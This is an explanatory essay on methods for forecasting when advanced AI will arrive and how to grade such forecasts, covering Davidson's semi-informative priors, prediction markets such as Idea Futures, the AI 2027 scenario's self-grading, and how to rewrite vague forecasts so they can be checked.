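Someone who distrusts every forecaster's date can start from how long people have pursued a goal without reaching it. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. The person has since heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

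The simplest method treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. An old rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, then puts the chance for the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. In 1956, this would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson's version has a more realistic starting point:

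Chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success in the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v sets how much each failure lowers the estimate, with a higher v meaning a smaller drop. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates v with a starting chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly sets v to 1.

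His central estimate for the first year is 1/300. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next one is 1/364, and the chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036 is about 4%. (Epoch AI gives 4% as the chance for the first year, which seems to be a mix-up with this result.)

The 1/300 comes from comparing AI with other long projects. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He gets a first-year chance of between 1/50 and 1/300, depending on how much he adjusts for the failures missing from that list. Famous mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. A first-year chance of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%. So this method also depends mostly on the choice of past cases, and Davidson calls all his arguments for the number fairly weak.

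The long run of failures lowers the probability only slightly. A starting chance of 1/300 a year gives a 5.1% probability of AGI over 16 years if there have been no failures, and 4.2% after 64 failures. The method gives a very low probability only to someone who would have believed in 1956 that AGI would take many centuries.

Davidson also tried measuring effort instead of time. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8% when he defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of AI research, and 15% when he defined it as a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. He combined all three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and published an estimate of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His plausible range for 2036 was 1% to 18%.

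He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025. The lower figure applies now if you think AI hasn't met his definition. But it relies on his 2021 forecasts of effort, including one that spending on computing for the largest system would reach $1 billion by 2036. Companies were already spending hundreds of millions in 2025, so a new calculation would need to recount the trials.

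The main objection is that the method ignores evidence of progress. At the end of 1996, counting from 1957 with a first-year chance of 1/300, it would have given a computer about a 0.3% chance of beating the world chess champion in a match in 1997, although Deep Blue had already won a game against Kasparov in February 1996. A first-year chance of 1/50 would have raised this only to about 1%.

Davidson acknowledges this weakness and presents the result as a starting point. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. As of late 2026, including the missing evidence would mostly raise those probabilities.

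A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on Less Wrong went further, calling the method useless and arguing that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" for AGI or give it a probability. Davidson's defence is that the trials don't have to be real. He also modelled AGI as a series of steps, and after a few decades of effort, the chance of AGI in the next year was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. That addresses the shape of the curve but doesn't explain where the 1/300 comes from. He wanted to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but had not done so.

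The method is still useful for working out how much a forecast relies on evidence of progress. The forecaster who allowed for errors both ways gives advanced AI a 72% chance by the end of 2036, or odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour. Davidson's 4.6% is about 21 to 1 against. To get from his figure to hers, she would have to judge the progress since 1956 to be about 50 times as likely if advanced AI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Recent progress may well be evidence that strong, but she shouldn't reach 50 by multiplying together the ratios from a dozen test results that improved for the same reason.

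### Common mistakes

One mistake is to discount a forecast twice. Suppose a forecaster knows that forecasters tend to be early, and so puts half the forecast's weight on a wait twice as long. If a reader then applies the same discount again, the ten-year chance falls from 58% to 42%, and the five-year chance from 25% to 16%. Readers can avoid this by checking whether the forecaster has already made the adjustment.

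A forecaster can also discount twice without noticing. The original forecast already gave a 16% chance that the wait would be more than twice the median, so a well-calibrated forecaster with that spread should expect a few delay ratios above 2. These ratios call for a correction only if they occur more often than the spread implies. Someone who discounts a forecast because AI researchers have missed their dates since the 1950s, and then averages it with Davidson's figure, also counts much of the same failure twice.

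Another mistake is to recalculate the median but not the range. The forecaster's original middle 80% range was 2.4–15 years. Giving half the weight to a forecast with twice the wait moves her median from 6 to 8.5 years and widens the range to 3–23 years. If she just added the same 2.5 years to both ends of the original range, she would get about 5–17 years. That would imply only about a 10% chance within five years, when the recalculated forecast gives 25%.

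Slower progress than expected can make a forecast less certain as well as later. The AI Futures Project told a reader that if its dates moved later, it might also become less confident, because the probability would spread over more years. A forecast can also become more certain while its median barely moves. In the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the dates changed little, but better models and evidence made the forecasters somewhat more confident.

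The most dangerous mistake is to ignore the chance of early arrival because the median is later. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His central 80% interval runs from three to 100 years, and he gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. In his interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he would not rule out arrival within nine months. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

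An early median doesn't rule out a long wait. By Ord's own odds, another book about the risks would have about a four in five chance of being in time, even though it would take about five years to have much effect. He once thought there was no time to write one.

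## Publishing forecasts that can be checked and revised

Strangers can grade a forecast fairly if it comes with a date, a probability, resolution criteria (the written rules that decide whether it came true), a named judge and a plan for someone to do the grading. The older communities often gave a date and occasionally a probability, but almost never the rest. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran or funded the best-known long-range forecasting studies never checked how the forecasts turned out.

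Forecasters at the time could word their predictions precisely. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against the actual figure of about 370. In 1964, by contrast, RAND's experts expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

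### Hanson's idea futures

The main exception, betting markets, developed among the Extropians. Robin Hanson thought of the idea in 1988, when he was starting to doubt the Xanadu hypertext project, and described it in *Extropy* a few years later. His *Idea Futures* proposed markets on questions such as when people would be able to build assemblers or upload their minds.

A trader gives a bank $1 and receives two coupons. One pays $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020, and the other pays $1 if nobody does. Exactly one will pay, so the bank risks nothing. Traders then buy and sell the coupons separately. If the first sells for 23 cents, the price implies about a 23% chance of a landing by 2020.

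Each coupon names a judge, a judging date and any special criteria. The judge's fee comes out of the coupons' value, so traders have a reason to sell before that date if the answer is already obvious, and the judge may never have to rule. If the stakes are too small to pay a judge, the bank holds a lottery. Suppose the coupons are worth $1,000, the judge may take 10%, and judging costs $1,000. The lottery gives a 10% chance of multiplying every coupon's value by ten, which would raise the judge's share to $1,000, and a 90% chance of making them all worthless. The average value stays the same, and traders still have to think about what the judge would decide.

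American gambling laws ruled out a public version with real money, so the first one on the web used play money. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, friends who met in a bar at the University of Calgary built it after one of them brought Hanson's article. They announced it on the Extropians' email list in September 1994 and had more than 600 players by the following April. The Los Angeles Daily News (1995) found about 150 claims on offer. Players received $50 of play money a week, and a coupon on Colin Powell running for president, which he did not do, cost 21 cents. The game later became the Foresight Exchange, but Kittlitz (1999) told the same email list in *Status of Idea Futures Project* that the plans to make a business of it had failed.

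Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001), in *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games*, found that the exchange's prices were reliable indicators of developments in science and technology, which is a good result for play money. But the exchange was less than seven years old, so they could only grade claims that had been settled within that time. A claim that something would happen by 2020 could have entered the sample only if it had come true very early.

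A smaller market shows how well one group forecast over a longer period. In 1999 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, let its Senior Associates bet real money on when it would award its Feynman Grand Prize. The $250,000 prize has unusually exact criteria, which *Feynman Grand Prize comments* (Hal, 1996) summarises as a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and is accurate to 0.1 nanometres, plus a simple adding machine in a cube half as wide, with 32 copies of each. The odds in the table come from the Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000).

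| Prize awarded by | Odds after the 1999 meeting | Odds after the 2000 meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15–18% | 25–30% | No |
| 2015 | 30–40% | 40–50% | No |
| 2020 | 60–65% | 65–75% | No |

The prize is still unclaimed, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes*. At the midpoint of each range, the 1999 odds have a Brier score of 0.18 and the 2000 odds have a score of 0.26, which is slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. The three claims depend on a single event, so these scores are weak evidence of the traders' general skill.

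The odds got worse between the two meetings partly because one person was nearly certain of an award by 2015 and bought every coupon on offer for less than 90 cents. Others sold, but prices didn't fall all the way back. Only Senior Associates could trade, so the people most likely to bet against nanotechnology weren't there.

### Why markets are weak on distant dates

If money earns 5% interest, a dollar that arrives in 30 years is worth 1/1.05³⁰ today, or about 23 cents. A trader who is certain that something will happen by then should therefore pay no more than 23 cents for the coupon. Anyone who reads the price as a probability will think an event that traders are sure of has a 23% chance, and one they give even odds has a 12% chance.

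Interest on savings also discourages people from correcting absurd prices. If a coupon on something impossible sells for 10 cents, you can bet against it by paying 90 cents for the opposite coupon and collecting $1 after 30 years, a return of about 0.35% a year. A savings account would pay more, so you don't make the bet, and the price stays at 10 cents.

Hanson's solution was to make the coupons pay out in shares or bonds, so that the winner also gets whatever the stake has earned. The Foresight Institute did something similar by putting its traders' money in a fund that follows the American stock market. This addresses the problem of lost returns, but traders still can't spend the money for decades, and both the bank and the judge have to last that long.

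Bets on catastrophe have another problem, which Hanson listed among the objections to his idea. Nobody can collect on a bet that nuclear war will destroy most of the world or that AI will kill everyone, so the price of such a coupon will be too low even if traders are worried.

Prediction markets do much better on questions that resolve soon. Hypermind's *Accuracy Report* (2026) covers a play-money market, mostly on elections and world politics, and found an average gap of about one percentage point between the market's prices and the results. For advanced AI, betting on next year's revenue or test scores makes more sense than betting on a date in the 2050s.

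### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", published in 2021, is a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. He tried to make it as realistic as he could, but he didn't present each sentence as a prediction. He also didn't attach probabilities, so a grader can check whether events happened when the story said they would but can't measure his calibration.

In *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*, Jonny Spicer marked seven of nine forecasts for 2022 completely correct, five of ten for 2023, and seven of 16 for 2024. The share fell each year, but the record is still impressive for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT. But Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario.

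Spicer thought the story somewhat underestimated what AI would be able to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives an example. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022, a delay ratio of about a third.

The vaguer sentences caused disagreement. In the story, hype about AI starts to fade in 2024 as growth in chatbot users slows. Without a number to check this against, Spicer listed it among the worst misses, while a reader thought it was "completely on the money".

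### AI 2027 and its dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario with much more detail and many more numbers. In it, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030. They still thought 2027, the year in the title, was the most likely single year, which is possible because a forecast with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median. For example, on a lognormal curve with a median wait of six years and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.7, the most likely wait is 3.7 years.

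*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a 2025 essay by a computational physicist, examined the calculations behind the dates. One of its main objections was to the assumption, in part of the model, that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. Under this assumption, task length reaches infinity on a fixed date, as Harry Stine's curves from 1961 did. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months.

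If each doubling takes less time than the last, the starting point has little effect on the arrival date. An AI that needs 10 more doublings to reach the goal gets there in 33 months, and one that needs 20 takes 44, although the second is about a thousand times further away. If every doubling took five months, the waits would be 50 and 100 months.

AI 2027 defended much of its model but dropped one of its arguments for acceleration. It also agreed that a graph it had shared wasn't typical of the model's results. By early 2026, progress on METR's task lengths was running at 66% of the pace on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. A grader could therefore judge the forecast too fast or about right, depending on whether they used the graph or the typical run.

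In December 2025 the team released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. Several newspapers reported a big delay. The next month, the team explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some of them had compared its old most likely year with its new median, which exaggerates the change. The team accepted some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

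Kokotajlo and Lifland then both moved their forecasts earlier in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland's median for automated programming went from early 2032 to mid-2030. That was roughly the same as his median a year before, although the milestone had become slightly easier.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario in public, with spreadsheets. The table gives some of the results from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the August 2026 update.

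| Forecast in AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's sales reach $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| American rivals three to nine months behind in late 2025 | Two months at most |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
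| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

In February the team put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the delay ratio would be 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The 65% figure depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 numerical forecasts were about computing power, so the team averaged within each subject first, which gave 58% to 66%. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team had a sensible reason to prefer the lower figures, and it published the higher ones too.

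The AI Futures Project reported that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. But the team had dropped some older forecasts from the list, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where the scenario had done badly, and some on computing power, where it had done better, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Grading February's full list again with August's data would show how much the estimate changed for the same forecasts.

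The scenario also left out some details that a grader needs. One reader of the AI Futures Project's newsletter asked when two of the scenario's fictional AI models were released and how long a task each could handle, because the website didn't make this clear. Another noted that the scenario never defined how often "frequently updated" meant.

### How panels and websites word AI questions

AI forecasts are easiest to grade when they predict a published score. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives an 85% chance that a leading AI system will score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* could grade a forecast of a 75% score on another test, Humanity's Last Exam, as false because the best score was 37.2%. However, it graded a prediction of an incident with billions in damage or hundreds dead as only "likely false" because the grader had no list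 of incidents to consult.

Other questions need more careful wording. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted that AI would play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. It ruled out special training and any software that gave the AI more help than an existing public test did. Without those conditions, an engineer could have written most of the winning strategy into the software. Checking the prediction still requires someone to decide how well a typical ten-year-old plays.

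Sometimes the interesting part of a forecast can't be measured. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* says it will avoid questions that can't be settled accurately, but it includes whether AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches and whether the mainstream view of AI has changed. A judge would help more with such questions than a better definition would. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel handles this by asking whether most of its own members will agree that an AI system has met the standard.

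### Open Philanthropy's own forecasts

Open Philanthropy made forecasting part of its ordinary paperwork. Staff who recommended a grant could record forecasts in a table with columns for the claim, its probability, a date and the eventual result. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and marked 743 of them true or false.

Some of the claims were as measurable as a test score. Others used a judge as an easy way to make a vague hope gradable, such as a 75% chance that a particular trusted expert would call a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

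The Brier score was 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have earned. The staff were fairly well calibrated but not very good at telling which events would happen, perhaps because they usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast.

The forecasters did badly when they were most confident. Only five of the eight events they gave more than a 90% chance happened. Eight is a tiny sample, but if each event had a 95% chance, three or more failures would happen less than 1% of the time. This is decent evidence of overconfidence, unless the three failures had a common cause.

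Prieto acknowledges several weaknesses in the exercise. The person who made a forecast usually graded it too, and may have chosen easy questions or been generous in doubtful cases. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for grading, and they may differ from the graded ones because many belonged to grants that were still running. Staff had reviewed 115 more but not graded them, for example because the wording was too vague, checking would have taken too long, or the grant never happened. A further 57 had no end date, so nobody could ever grade them as false.

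Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones, but only 13% had horizons of four years or more, and staff may have avoided long-range questions that seemed impossible to forecast. We can therefore learn little from these results about forecasts of advanced AI.

### Reaching a milestone in letter but not in spirit

RAND's IQ-test question was much easier to judge than the question it replaced, which was about machines becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. But language models have probably reached the required score while people still run the world, so the claim came true as worded without the change it was meant to measure.

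A forecast can also fail as worded but seem right in spirit. AI 2027 predicted that programmers would give AI agents instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams. The forecasters decided that the "spirit" of this was right because people were using agents more independently, although not especially through those two programs. They also measured public interest in AI with a survey whose results barely changed, and now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey. They may be right both times. But if forecasters can appeal to the spirit of a forecast whenever its wording turns out wrong, they will rarely judge themselves wrong, as Ray Kurzweil's grades for his own forecasts suggest.

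A milestone can be met without showing what the forecaster meant it to show. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating in one sentence what the milestone is meant to show and making a second forecast about that. For example, a forecast that AI will pass a programming test could go with a forecast of how many programmers a large company will employ. The milestone forecast should be scored exactly as worded, and someone other than the forecaster should judge separately whether what it was meant to show has happened. If the two judgments often differ, the forecaster is choosing poor milestones.

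### Revisions that hide the original claim

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a revision can erase the record of the original, as Paul Ehrlich's edit to his famine forecast did.

A revision can also change what the forecast is about. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for other delays, such as government action, although some of the authors had been assuming none. If governments slow AI down, the new forecasts will be void, whereas a grader could have marked the old ones wrong. The team announced the change, but someone who saw only the edited documents could still misjudge the older dates.

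Publishing a revised forecast alongside the old one is safer than overwriting it. Each version should keep its date, its author's name, its definition and its conditions, and include a note on whether the headline year is a median or the most likely year. Graders should score every version and weight each score by how long that version stood. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance for the first nine months of a year and 20% for the last three, and it doesn't happen. The Brier score is 0.64 for the first period and 0.04 for the second, so the average over the year is 0.49. Grading only the final version would give 0.04, which would make the forecaster look far more accurate than they were over the whole year.

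### Rewriting a vague forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it was unclear how likely Anthropic thought this was. It also warns that if the company kept its strongest systems internal, the public might have to wait to learn whether the forecast was right. The table shows one way to make the forecast gradable.

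| Part | Anthropic's version | Gradable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Powerful AI emerges | At least one such AI system exists, whether or not it is on sale |
| Standard | Matches Nobel Prize winners | On at least 10 of 20 unpublished research problems per field, its work after a week is as good as a leading scientist's |
| Who counts as leading | Not stated | Winners of any prize on a list fixed in advance |
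| Fields | Most | At least four of biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics, computer science and engineering |
| Deadline | Late 2026 or early 2027 | System exists by 31 March 2027, tests finish by 30 September 2027 |
| Probability | "We expect" | 60% |
| Judge | None | Three specialists per field, who don't know which work is the AI's, chosen by a named outside evaluator |
| If there is no test | Not stated | False if the forecaster's own company refuses access, otherwise void |

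The 60% is only an example of what "we expect" might mean. The rule about access is there to stop Anthropic from avoiding a bad grade by keeping its best system from the judges.

Most prizewinning work also takes much longer than a week, so a system could pass this test and still be unable to make a great discovery. A second forecast could address that ability, such as a 40% chance that at least six of nine named scientists will agree, by the same September date, that the system can do most of a leading researcher's intellectual work.

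Anyone who adopts this version in December 2026 is making a new forecast, with 21 more months of evidence than Anthropic had. The original should stay beside it and be scored separately. With a probability of 60%, the new forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16 if the system passes and 0.36 if it fails.
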